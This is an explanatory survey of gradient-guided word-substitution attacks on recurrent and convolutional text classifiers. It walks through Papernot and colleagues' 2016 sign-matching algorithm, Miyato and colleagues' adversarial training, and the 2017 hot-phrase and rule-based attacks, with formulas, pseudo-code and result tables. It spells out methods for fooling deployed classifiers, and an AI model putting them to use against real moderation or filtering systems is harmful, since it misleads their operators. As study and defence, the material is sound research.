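# Gradient-guided word substitution attacks on recurrent and convolutional text classifiers

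## Word embeddings, the two kinds of classifier, and input gradients

A gradient-guided word substitution attack replaces a few words of a text so that a neural network misclassifies it, and uses the network's derivatives to choose the replacements. The target is a text classifier, a program that assigns labels to text, such as positive or negative to a film review. The attacker wants an adversarial example, which is an input changed so that the classifier errs although a human reader would still give it the original label. Researchers first built such inputs for image classifiers, in 2013 and 2014. In 2016 Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues applied the idea to a recurrent network that classified film reviews, in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*.

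Recurrent and convolutional text classifiers first convert each word into a list of numbers, and their output varies smoothly with those numbers. The attacks all rely on this smoothness, which lets them apply calculus to the numbers. Most of the difficulty of the subject arises because calculus does not apply to the words themselves.

### From words to vectors

A classifier of this kind has a fixed vocabulary. Papernot and colleagues (2016) attacked one with 10,000 frequent words and a special entry for everything else. Each word has an integer index, which is used to look up the word's vector, or word embedding, in a table called the embedding matrix. *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014) gives this matrix one column per vocabulary word and trains its entries along with the rest of the network. The embeddings have 10 coordinates in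 that paper and 128 in the classifier that Papernot and colleagues attacked. A review of 71 words, about the average length in the 2016 experiment, therefore reaches the network as 71 × 128 = 9,088 numbers.

Many classifiers start with word vectors already trained on a much larger body of text than their own training data. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, used 300-coordinate word2vec vectors trained on 100 billion words of Google News. Such vectors place words near each other when they appear in similar contexts, as antonyms do. In the word2vec vectors, the nearest neighbour of "bad" is "good". After Kim trained the vectors further on film-review sentences, the four words closest to "bad" were "terrible", "horrible", "lousy" and "stupid". An attacker who treats nearby words as synonyms will therefore sometimes substitute an antonym, and how often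 depends on how the vectors were trained.

A small invented example will help with the arithmetic. Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates, and that four of the words in the vocabulary are these:

| Word | Embedding (e₁, e₂) |
|---|---|
| good | (1, 1) |
| fine | (0.8, 0.9) |
| decent | (0.4, 1.3) |
| awful | (−1.5, −0.5) |

The classifier has correctly labelled a review containing "good" as positive, and the attacker wants to replace that word.

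### Two ways of reading the sequence

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time. It keeps a vector called the hidden state and updates it at each word, using the word's embedding and the previous state. In the plain version recent words quickly crowd out older ones. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second vector, the cell state, which serves as an explicit memory, and gates that control what enters and leaves it. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies another vector coordinate by coordinate. In the notation of Tixier (2018), in *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP*, the forget gate at word t is

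fₜ = σ(U xₜ + W hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the word's embedding, hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state, σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets U, W and b. The input gate iₜ and the output gate oₜ have the same form with weights of their own. A fourth layer, with the hyperbolic tangent in place of σ, produces candidate content c̃ₜ for the memory. The updates are then

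cₜ = fₜ ∘ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ∘ c̃ₜ

hₜ = tanh(cₜ) ∘ oₜ

where ∘ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. If the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate near 0, the memory passes a word almost untouched, so a word early in the review can still matter at the end.

The network now has one hidden state per word. Papernot and colleagues averaged these states into a single vector for the whole text, an operation called mean pooling, and fed that vector to a final layer that scores each class.

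Kim's convolutional network has no running memory. It slides a set of filters along the text, each of which looks at a window of k consecutive words. A filter w gives the window starting at word i the value

aᵢ = f(w · [xᵢ, …, xᵢ₊ₖ₋₁] + b)

with f a simple non-linear function. A text of n words yields n − k + 1 such values per filter, and max-over-time pooling keeps only the largest of them. Kim used windows of 3, 4 and 5 words with 100 filters each, so every sentence, long or short, comes out as 300 numbers for the final layer. A filter that has learned to respond to "not very good" responds equally wherever the phrase stands. The choice of the single maximum held up well: *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) compared it with averaging, with maxima over local regions and with keeping the several largest values, and it came out ahead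 of all of them for sentence classification.

Max pooling keeps only the highest-scoring window for each filter. A word outside all of these windows has a gradient of exactly zero, because small changes to it do not affect the output. A large change to the word might still create a new highest-scoring window, but an attacker cannot predict this from the gradient. Mean pooling over an LSTM's hidden states does not exclude words in this way, because each word affects its own hidden state and all later ones.

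### Loss, logits and the input gradient

The final layer of either network produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss measures the classifier's error during training, and for these classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In Tixier's examples, the loss is 0.22 when that probability is 0.8, 0.51 when it is 0.6, and 2.3 when it is 0.1.

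Training uses backpropagation to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker holds the parameters fixed and uses backpropagation to compute the input gradient, which for text is the derivative of the loss, or of a class score, with respect to each word's embedding. This gives every word in the text a vector with as many coordinates as its embedding.

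One backward pass computes the gradients for all the words. The network first runs forwards and stores its intermediate values. The algorithm then starts from the derivative at the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer towards the input, reusing the result from each layer in the next. For an LSTM, it first unrolls the recurrence into a chain of identical copies, one per word. The derivative that arrives at copy t accounts for every route by which word t can affect the output. The algorithm uses it to compute both the gradient for that word's embedding and the derivative passed to copy t − 1. The crude alternative for the 71-word review would be to change each of the 9,088 numbers slightly and rerun the classifier each time.

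It makes less difference than one might think whether the attacker differentiates the loss or a logit. Take two classes and a single logit z for "positive", so that the probability is p = σ(z). On a positive review the gradient of the loss is −(1 − p) times the gradient of z. The factor is the same for every word and every coordinate, so both gradients pick out the same direction of attack and rank the words in the same order. Only the size differs: at p = 0.99 the loss gradient is a hundredth of the other. Papernot and colleagues differentiated the logits because the computation is more stable. (With three or more classes the loss mixes several logits, and the two can disagree.)

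*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) uses the gradient to approximate the class score near the current embeddings as a linear function, the gradient times the embedding plus a constant. It uses the size of each derivative to show which words a prediction is sensitive to. On the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", a simple recurrent network showed high sensitivity only to the second clause, yet it correctly classified the sentence as very negative. The prediction depended on the first clause, but the derivatives there were small. A derivative describes the response to a tiny change in the embedding, and replacing a word usually changes the embedding by more than that.

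In the invented example, let e be whatever embedding stands in the place of "good" while the rest of the review stays as it is. The score for the positive class is

s(e) = 0.8(e₁ − 1) + 0.2(e₂ − 1) − 3(e₁ − 1)(e₂ − 1)

The score s is 0 at "good", and only changes from that value matter. Its derivative is 0.8 − 3(e₂ − 1) with respect to e₁ and 0.2 − 3(e₁ − 1) with respect to e₂. At the point (1, 1) both bracketed terms are 0, so the gradient is (0.8, 0.2). An attacker following the gradient to lower s would reduce both coordinates, mainly the first. The last term of s represents the non-linearity of a real network. It contributes nothing to the gradient at "good" but a good deal to the score further away.

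### Small steps in images and in text

For images the attacker can follow the gradient quite literally. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, sets

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, J the loss and ε a small number. Every pixel value moves by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, the method made GoogLeNet, an image classifier, label a panda a gibbon. On handwritten digits with a much larger ε of 0.25 it drove one simple classifier to an error rate of 99.9%.

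Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect to near-linearity. If a network is roughly linear, the change in its output is the sum of the changes that all the pixels contribute, so doubling the number of pixels doubles the effect even though no pixel changes by more. They list LSTMs among the networks deliberately designed to be near-linear for ease of training, which gave reason to expect that recurrent classifiers would be vulnerable too. Their method is designed for speed, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that it does not look for the smallest change that works. Other image attacks choose the step differently. One uses the forward derivative, which measures how each output responds to each input, and another, DeepFool, repeatedly treats the classifier as linear.

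All of this relies on the fact that every point near an image, in any direction, is also an image, and one that looks the same to a viewer. Embedding space lacks this property. Applying the sign method to the invented example with ε = 0.1 to lower the score moves "good" from (1, 1) to (0.9, 0.9), which is not the embedding of any word. Papernot and colleagues write that "the set of legitimate word embeddings is finite". The problem gets worse with more dimensions. With 128 coordinates, the sign of the gradient can take 2¹²⁸ different patterns, more than 10³⁸, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words can match almost none of them. An attack that stops at the perturbed vector has not changed any text. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) raises this reservation about early work that perturbed an LSTM's embeddings.

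The size of a change is also less meaningful in text than in images. For images, a limit on how much any pixel changes is a reasonable proxy for what a viewer notices. For text, one can count the changed words, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) observe in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* that two edits with the same count may differ greatly in meaning, since one may replace a word with a near-synonym and the other with its opposite.

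### What the attacker can see

Computing an input gradient requires the network's parameters, and an attack that uses them is a white-box attack. A score-based black-box attack only submits texts and reads the class probabilities the model returns. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) lists two other black-box types. A transfer-based attacker builds examples against a substitute model, hoping they also fool the target. A decision-based attacker sees only the predicted label and often needs up to tens of thousands of very similar queries.

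Terms for an attacker's access vary in the literature on text. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) uses "soft-label" for access to the probabilities and "hard-label" for access to the class only. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) calls access to probabilities "grey-box". Xu and colleagues had used that term for an attacker who trains a generator of adversarial examples with full access to the target and afterwards no longer needs the target.

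White-box access is the less realistic assumption, since companies seldom publish their classifiers' parameters. Xu and colleagues defend studying it because the attacker's full knowledge exposes a model's weaknesses and allows them to be analyzed mathematically. Someone who queries an image classifier can change one pixel slightly and estimate a derivative from the change in the scores. But a text classifier behind an interface accepts words, so an attacker can't, for example, lower the first coordinate of the embedding of "good" by 0.01.

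### What an adversarial text has to do

An adversarial text has to fool the classifier, keep its original label for human readers, and read naturally. Running the classifier checks the first requirement, but the other two depend on how people read the text. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) tests these two separately, as validity and naturalness. For validity, it compares how accurately people classify the altered and original texts. For naturalness, it measures whether readers suspect tampering and can identify the altered words, and it counts grammatical errors.

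*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) further divides the demands on the text into meaning, grammar, overlap in characters with the original, and freedom from suspicion. It illustrates these with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters the meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" breaks the grammar. "Am I gonna compare thee" preserves both, but any reader who knows the period will suspect it. The paper adds that suspicion depends on the setting, since a sentence that passes in a kindergartner's homework may stand out in an academic paper.

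Word substitutions that preserve a text's meaning usually preserve its correct label too, so attacks that cannot have a reader check the label at every step try to preserve the meaning. Morris and colleagues give an exception. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

For sentiment, the common failure is much cruder. Changing "a good film" to "a bad film" flips the classifier's output from positive to negative, and an automatic test that compares the new prediction with the old label records a successful attack. But a human reader's label flips too, so the classifier has made no mistake and the swap fails the second demand. In the invented example, "awful" is this kind of word. It lies far off in the direction that lowers the score, so an attacker free to choose any word would pick it. A genuine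 attack has to use words like "fine" and "decent", which would not change a reader's verdict on the film.

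## 2016: The first attack, on a recurrent movie-review classifier

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues tried to adapt attacks on image classifiers to a recurrent network that reads words. Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt when they surveyed adversarial text in 2019. One obstacle was that a recurrent network feeds its hidden state back into itself, and the chain rule does not apply directly to a computation that contains a loop. A technique from the late 1980s removes the loop exactly. The attack must also choose replacement words from a finite table of embeddings. The 2016 paper handles this restriction only with a heuristic, which has drawn most of the later criticism.

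### Unfolding the loop

Take the plainest recurrent network, with one hidden neuron, an input xₜ at each step and an output yₜ:

hₜ = tanh(w hₜ₋₁ + u xₜ + b)

yₜ = v hₜ + c

The state hₜ depends on hₜ₋₁, which depends on hₜ₋₂, and so on. Unfolding substitutes each state into the next until only inputs remain. After three steps the output is

y₃ = v tanh(w tanh(w tanh(w h₀ + u x₁ + b) + u x₂ + b) + u x₃ + b) + c

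This expression is long but contains no loop, and the chain rule applies to it. Since the derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², the effect of the first input on the third output is

∂y₃/∂x₁ = v · (1 − h₃²) w · (1 − h₂²) w · (1 − h₁²) u

Each step between the input and the output multiplies the gradient by a factor of the form (1 − h²)w. When these factors are below 1, the gradient shrinks quickly, and the early words of a long review would have almost none. The LSTM's designers added its memory cell to counter this shrinkage during training, but the cell also gives an attacker usable gradients for early words.

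The movie-review classifier uses mean pooling, so the gradient for a word is the sum of the contributions through its own hidden state and every later one, divided by the length of the review.

### The forward derivative

The quantity that Papernot and colleagues compute comes from an earlier attack on images, in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), whose lead author was also Papernot. The forward derivative is the Jacobian matrix of the network, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input:

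J[i, j] = ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ

The fast gradient sign method differentiates the loss, which is a single number. The forward derivative has a separate column for each class, so an attacker can look for inputs that raise the score of one chosen class and lower the others. On handwritten digits, the 2015 attack based on the forward derivative reached its chosen wrong class for 97.10% of its targets, and the successful images differed from the originals in 4.02% of their pixels on average.

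For text, the Jacobian needs a third index because each word is a vector. A 71-word review with 128 coordinates per word and two classes yields 71 × 128 × 2 derivatives. The 2015 procedure is called "forward" because it works from the input layer towards the output. Backpropagation from each logit gives the same derivatives, and it takes much less computation when there are thousands of inputs and two outputs.

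A film review has only two possible labels, so Papernot and colleagues skip the step of choosing a target class. They use only the Jacobian column for the class the classifier currently assigns, and try to lower that class's score.

### Logits against probabilities

They take the derivatives at the logits. Let z be the logit of the current class minus the logit of the other class, so that the current class has probability p = σ(z). The chain rule gives

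∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂x

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and 0.000045 when z = 10. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017) derives the same factor for the softmax with any number of classes, and uses logits in its attack on image captioning for this reason. An attack that uses only the signs of the gradient still works when the factor is tiny, because multiplying by a small positive number changes no sign, but it fails when the factor is exactly zero. At z = 18, single precision rounds p to 1, so 1 − p becomes 0 and every sign is lost. Papernot and colleagues attacked training reviews, and a classifier that has fitted those perfectly is likely to be very confident on them.

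Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found an extreme case in image classifiers. A training method meant as a defence had made the logits so large that the gradients of the probabilities vanished. The absolute values of the logits summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. When Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100 before the softmax, the gradients returned and the attack succeeded on 96.4% of images.

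Using logits has its own drawback. Papernot and colleagues justify the single column by pointing out that, with two classes, lowering one probability necessarily raises the other. That is true of probabilities, which sum to 1, but not of logits, as *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* acknowledges. Suppose a swap lowers the logit for "positive" from 4 to 3 and the logit for "negative" from 1 to −1. The lead of "positive" grows from 3 to 4, so the classifier becomes more confident in it. Differentiating the gap between the two logits would avoid the problem with no extra computation.

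### Choosing a word by its signs

Let x be the original review, y the label the classifier gives it, D the dictionary and x* the working copy. Algorithm 1 of the 2016 paper runs as follows:

1. Run the classifier on x, record y, and copy x to x*.
2. If the classifier no longer gives x* the label y, stop and return x*.
3. Select a word position i in x*.
4. Find the dictionary word z that minimises ‖sgn(x*[i] − z) − sgn(J(x)[i, y])‖.
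5. Put that word at position i and go back to step 2.

Here sgn replaces every coordinate by +1, −1 or 0 according to its sign. (The printed formula has the norm bars around the whole minimisation, an evident slip. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*, restate it with the bars in the right place.)

The order of the subtraction matters. Near the original word, replacing x with z changes the logit of the current class by about J · (z − x). If x − z has the same sign as J in every coordinate, every term of this product is negative and the logit falls. The algorithm uses x − z, but Papernot and colleagues' prose describes the difference as the new word's embedding minus the old one's. Matching that difference to the sign of J would raise the logit and strengthen the prediction.

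Because of this slip, later papers use different versions of the rule. Rosenberg and colleagues follow the algorithm. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reimplements the rule as a baseline, using the order given in the prose and the gradient of "the predicted probability". If that means the probability of the class currently predicted, the formula favors substitutions that raise this probability, when the attack needs to lower it.

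Every coordinate where the two sign patterns disagree adds 2 to the difference, so under the usual Euclidean norm the rule simply picks the word with the fewest disagreements. In the invented example the gradient at "good" is (0.8, 0.2), with signs (+, +). The three candidates compare like this:

| Candidate | good − candidate | Signs | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | (0.2, 0.1) | (+, +) | 0 |
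| awful | (2.5, 1.5) | (+, +) | 0 |
| decent | (0.6, −0.3) | (+, −) | 1 |

The rule ranks "fine" and "awful" equally, ahead of "decent", although "awful" is thirteen times as far from "good" as "fine" is and would reverse the meaning of the review. It ignores the length of the step. It also ignores the sizes of the derivatives, so the disagreement that rules out "decent" gets full weight even though it is on the coordinate with the smaller derivative. The dot-product rule used from December 2017 onward includes both the step length and the derivative sizes.

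With 128 coordinates, no word can be expected to match all of the gradient's signs. If the signs behaved like independent coin tosses, the best of 10,000 words would match about 85 of them, and the rule doesn't ensure that the 43 mismatches fall where the derivatives are small. The search must also exclude the current word. Its difference from itself is zero in every coordinate, so its distance from the gradient's signs is √128 ≈ 11.3, less than the 13.1 for a word with 43 mismatches.

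Later papers often misdescribe the method. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, write that it perturbs a word's embedding and then moves to the nearest real word. That procedure would favour close neighbours, whereas sign matching does not depend on distance.

### The experiment

Papernot and colleagues trained their LSTM on a little over 2,000 film reviews and tested it on 500. It correctly classified every training review and 78.21% of the test reviews. The attack then made it misclassify every training review by changing an average of 9.18 words in a review of 71.06, or about one word in eight.

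The authors print only one example, the negative review "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." The attack replaced the first word, and the classifier labelled "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" positive. Readers will still understand the garbled sentence as a complaint, so it meets the definition of an adversarial example. The authors comment that the algorithm inserts words with highly positive connotations. Wang and colleagues later entered both sentences into a commercial sentiment service from the company ParallelDots, and its classification also changed from negative to positive. Substituting a single strong word can evidently fool a classifier that the attacker has never seen, but one example doesn't show how often this happens.

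A smaller experiment in the same paper used sequences of numbers instead of words. The authors trained a plain recurrent network on 100 synthetic pairs of sequences, in which each output step depended on an input one or two steps earlier. They used the Jacobian to find which inputs to alter to change two chosen output values. Large changes at input steps 4 and 6 altered output steps 5 and 8, which matches the delays built into the data. Because the inputs were numbers, the attacker could change them by any amount without searching a dictionary. The authors presented this result as an illustration and left its measurement to later work.

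### Weighing the result

The 100% success rate is less impressive than it looks, because the algorithm keeps replacing words until the label changes. With no limit on replacements, an attack will nearly always succeed, so the average of 9.18 replaced words is more informative. However, the paper doesn't report how many replacements it would take to flip the same reviews with randomly chosen words, or with strongly positive or negative words chosen without a gradient, so it is unclear how much the Jacobian contributed.

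All 2,000 attacked reviews came from the classifier's training set, which it had memorised, and it misclassified more than a fifth of new reviews. This makes the number of words changed harder to interpret. The classifier's high confidence on familiar reviews should make them harder to flip, but an overfitted network may react erratically to any change in a text it has memorised. Papernot and colleagues report no attack on the 500 test reviews, and they call their experiments a preliminary validation that needs to be extended to other recurrent networks and datasets.

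The algorithm also doesn't specify how to choose the word to replace in step 3. Gao and colleagues and the 2019 survey describe the choice as random, while Rosenberg and colleagues describe a pass over the words of the review. Some words have much larger derivatives in the Jacobian than others, but the attack does not use this information to choose a word. Yang and colleagues tested the sign rule at random positions, with replacements from the 500 most frequent words, against a convolutional classifier of film reviews and an LSTM that sorts questions by topic. They rated its success "Low". On the LSTM, a variant that chose the positions with the largest gradients beat one of their own two new attacks.

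Another weakness is that step 4, as written, uses J(x), the Jacobian computed on the original review. By the ninth replacement the text has changed in eight places, and in an LSTM the gradient at one word depends on the words around it. The 2015 image attack recomputed its derivatives after every change. If the 2016 program followed its pseudo-code, it chose its last words using outdated gradients, which may have raised the number of changes. Recomputing would have required one more backward pass per replacement.

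The most serious objection is that the attack has no constraint to preserve a review's meaning. It searches the whole dictionary, and a word that agrees with the gradient's signs may have any sense and any part of speech. Rosenberg and colleagues unintentionally show the problem by illustrating the attack with a change from "the best movie" to "the worst movie", after which a classifier should change its label. Papernot and colleagues asked no readers to judge the altered reviews, so nobody knows how many of the 2,000 still deserved their original label after about nine replacements. They list grammar and meaning as future work.

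A later experiment suggests how much the attack depends on this freedom. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, restricted the sign rule to synonyms and ran it on 200 texts from each of three datasets, against a convolutional network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM. On news articles the LSTM's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 61.5%, an attack success rate of 32%. Across the nine combinations of dataset and classifier, the success rate ranged from about 16% to 50%. This is a large drop from the original 100%, though only a rough comparison, because the classifiers and datasets differ from those of 2016. The attack was also slow for one that uses the gradient, taking 1,676 seconds for the 200 news articles on the LSTM, because the words it picked had little effect and it had to replace many of them.

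The claim in the paper's title, that one can craft adversarial input sequences for a recurrent network, still holds despite these objections. Unfolding an LSTM gives exact gradients with respect to its inputs, and following them even crudely leads to words that change its decision.

### Perturbations that never become words

In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) perturb the embeddings of a review and train the classifier to give the right answer anyway. They do not map the perturbed embeddings back to the same finite table of word embeddings, so the method produces no text. They state that it is "no longer intended as a defense", because a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and an adversary presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. Its purpose is regularisation, which means keeping a model from fitting its training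 data too closely so that it does better on new data.

A limit on the size of the perturbation means little if the network can enlarge its embeddings. Training could make every embedding a thousand times longer, and a step of fixed length would then be negligible. Miyato and colleagues therefore normalise each word's embedding vₖ, using the frequency fⱼ of each word j in the training data:

v̄ₖ = (vₖ − E(v)) / √Var(v), with E(v) = Σⱼ fⱼ vⱼ and Var(v) = Σⱼ fⱼ (vⱼ − E(v))²

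Each coordinate then has mean 0 and variance 1 over the running text. Let s be all the normalised embeddings of a review placed end to end, y its correct label and θ̂ the current parameters, held constant. The perturbation is

r = −ε g / ‖g‖₂, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s; θ̂)

The vector g points in the direction that makes the correct label more probable, so r is a step of length ε in the opposite direction. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus the loss at the perturbed point, −log p(y | s + r; θ). Unlike the sign method's step, this one is proportional to the gradient, so words with larger derivatives move further. If only "good" moved in the invented example, a step of length 0.1 would take it from (1, 1) to about (0.90, 0.98). No word has that vector, but training does not require one.

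A second version, virtual adversarial training, needs no labels, so it can also train on unlabelled reviews. It looks for the small perturbation that most changes the classifier's output probabilities, and trains the classifier to keep those probabilities steady under it. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal. The divergence is at its minimum at the unperturbed text, so its gradient there is zero. The method therefore takes a tiny random step first and computes the gradient at the new point.

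The classifier was an LSTM whose weights came from a language model trained beforehand on the same kind of text. These are its error rates on test data, in per cent:

| Dataset | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 7.39 | 6.21 | 5.91 | 6.09 |
| Elec, reviews of electronics | 6.24 | 5.61 | 5.54 | 5.40 |
| RCV1, news topics | 7.40 | 7.12 | 7.05 | 6.97 |
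| Rotten Tomatoes, review snippets | 17.9 | 16.8 | 19.1 | 16.6 |
| DBpedia, encyclopedia categories | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.76 | not reported |

On the 25,000 IMDB test reviews, the best model made about 370 fewer mistakes than the baseline and matched the best earlier system, which had an error rate of 5.94%. Normalisation alone made almost no difference; the error without it was 7.33%. The exception in the table is virtual adversarial training on the Rotten Tomatoes snippets, which increased the error. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the loss on millions of unlabelled Amazon reviews outweighed the few, very short labelled snippets.

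They also ran the control that the sign-matching experiment lacked, replacing the adversarial step with random noise of scaled size. On IMDB the noise reduced the error only to 7.20%, or 6.78% with unlabelled reviews included. Noise helped less than the adversarial step because an average IMDB review has 239 words of 256 coordinates each, and in more than 61,000 dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. To a first approximation, a random step typically changes the loss by about 1/250 as much as an adversarial step of the same length.

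Adversarial training also rearranged the embeddings. In the baseline, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", but it dropped to 19th after adversarial training and to 21st after virtual adversarial training, while "decent", "great", "nice" and "fine" took the top places. Because a small step in the embeddings must no longer reverse the classifier's prediction, words that are grammatically interchangeable but opposite in sentiment have to move apart. An attacker who draws substitutes from a classifier's own nearest neighbours would therefore find fewer antonyms among them.

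The technique remained in use for training longer than it did for attacks. *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function* (2020) trains an LSTM with the same perturbation of the embeddings, applied to the labelled texts. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) observes that these perturbations typically match no word in the dictionary, which makes it hard to explain what the adversary did or why the training helps. The method also isn't designed to protect against word substitution, so Wang and colleagues left it out of their 2020 comparison of defences. They trained on texts with real words swapped in, as did other work from 2020 and 2021.

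## 2017: Using gradients to decide which words to change

The algorithm of Papernot and colleagues has a rule for choosing the new word but none for choosing its position. In 2017 two groups instead used the gradient to find the words that a prediction depends on, and took the replacements from phrase lists or dictionaries or made them up. Ranking words this way requires a single importance score for each word, but the gradient for each word is a vector.

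### Hot phrases

Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) began *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* by applying the fast gradient sign method directly to text. Their target was a convolutional network that sorts encyclopedia descriptions into 14 classes. It reads text one character at a time, representing each character as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The method made the network label a description of a Suzuki motorcycle "company" instead of "means of transportation", but it also turned the spaces into letters, producing strings like "aisaaadualepurposecmotorcyclecmanufac". Changing only the characters with the largest gradients still produced errors a reader would notice, such as "purboce matorcyclebmaaufacturea".

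They therefore used the gradient only to locate important phrases:

1. For every training text, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each character's vector, and mark the 50 characters with the largest single components.
2. Call a word hot if it contains at least three marked characters, and join neighbouring hot words into a hot phrase.
3. Count the hot phrases of each class. The most frequent are its hot training phrases.

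For the class "building", the list starts with "historic" (7,279 occurrences), "building" and "church", but "is a" and "is" are also in the top ten, so a word with a large gradient may have little to do with the class. Applying the first two steps to the text under attack gives its hot sample phrases, which show where to make changes. The hot training phrases of the desired class show what to add. The procedure for Kim's word-level network is the same, without the character step.

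A person then edits the text in one of three ways:

- **Insertion.** Adding "historic" before a hot phrase in a description of the Uganda Securities Exchange changed the label from "company" (99.7% confidence) to "building" (88.6%). When one phrase is not enough, the attacker wraps several in a sentence, which may be false. One such sentence gave a light aircraft a role in a romantic movie, and the network labelled the aircraft a film.
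- **Modification.** The attacker misspells a hot phrase or swaps in a character that looks similar. Changing "film" to "flim" moved one text from "film" (99.6%) to "company" (99.0%).
- **Removal.** The attacker deletes an inessential adjective or adverb. Removing "British" from a description of a television series cut the confidence in "film" from 95.5% to 60.5%, which was not enough to change the label.

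Liang and colleagues also checked the misspelling against the gradient. All the derivatives for the two swapped letters had the right sign, meaning that the swap should raise the loss for "film" and lower it for "company". But their sum predicts a rise of only about 0.07 in the loss for "film". The actual rise was at least 4.6, because the probability of "film" fell from 99.6% to at most 1%. The prediction was far too low because the loss gradient is tiny when the classifier is so confident.

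In the main experiment they made 26 such texts, moving one description into each of the 13 other classes and one description from each of those classes into another. Each text took an average of 2.5 insertions, one modification and 0.6 removals. They gave 23 students 20 texts each, half of them altered. The students classified 94.8% of the altered texts correctly and 94.2% of the originals. They marked 240 places as tampered with, and 12 of these were among the 594 real changes.

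These results are good evidence that such texts exist and can escape notice. They do not give an attack success rate, because Liang and colleagues report no failed attempts and a person spent about 15 minutes on each text. For Kim's network, the paper shows only individual examples, such as a positive review of *Spider-Man* that the classifier labeled negative when "last summer" became "last boring summer". Blanking out words and querying the classifier found about 80% of the same hot training phrases, so the gradient was more a convenience than a necessity here.

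### An automatic version

Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, replaced the human editor with rules. They define the contribution of a word w to the current label y by deleting it from the text s:

C(w) = p(y | s) − p(y | s without w), if the label stays y

C(w) = p(y | s) + p(y′ | s without w), if the label changes to y′

With two classes, p(y′) is 1 − p(y), so the second line equals the first plus 1. Any word whose deletion alone flips the label therefore ranks above every word whose deletion does not.

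Computing C exactly takes one run of the classifier per word. For long texts, Samanta and Mehta approximate it by −∇J, the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the word, which takes one backward pass for the whole text. They describe their classifier's inputs as word counts, so the derivative for a word is a single number, and its negative estimates how much the loss would rise if one occurrence of the word were removed. If the inputs are embeddings, the same formula gives a vector for each word, and they do not say how to reduce it to a single number.

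The attack ranks the words once, at the start, and takes them in order of contribution:

1. If the word is an adverb with a high contribution, delete it. (The paper gives no threshold for "high".)
2. Otherwise, pick the candidate that contributes least to the current label. If the word is an adjective and the candidate an adverb, insert the candidate before it. In all other cases replace the word.
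3. Run the classifier, and stop if the label has changed.

The candidate set contains synonyms, typing errors that happen to be real words ("god" or "goods" for "good"), and genre keywords, whose sentiment depends on the kind of film. "Hilarious" is praise for a comedy and criticism for a horror film, but the classifier isn't given the genre. The attack therefore picks keywords that are typical of the opposite label across all reviews but typical of the current label within the film's genre. A genre keyword may replace a word only if both have the same part of speech.

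Samanta and Mehta tested the attack on convolutional classifiers for IMDB film reviews and for guessing the gender of Twitter users. All figures in this table are percentages, and the last row can be calculated from the other three.

| | IMDB, with genre keywords | IMDB, without them | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 74.53 | 74.53 | 63.43 |
| Accuracy after the attack | 32.55 | 57.31 | 50.10 |
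| Texts whose label the attack flipped | 90.64 | 42.76 | 58.53 |
| Attack success rate | 89 | 40 | 57 |

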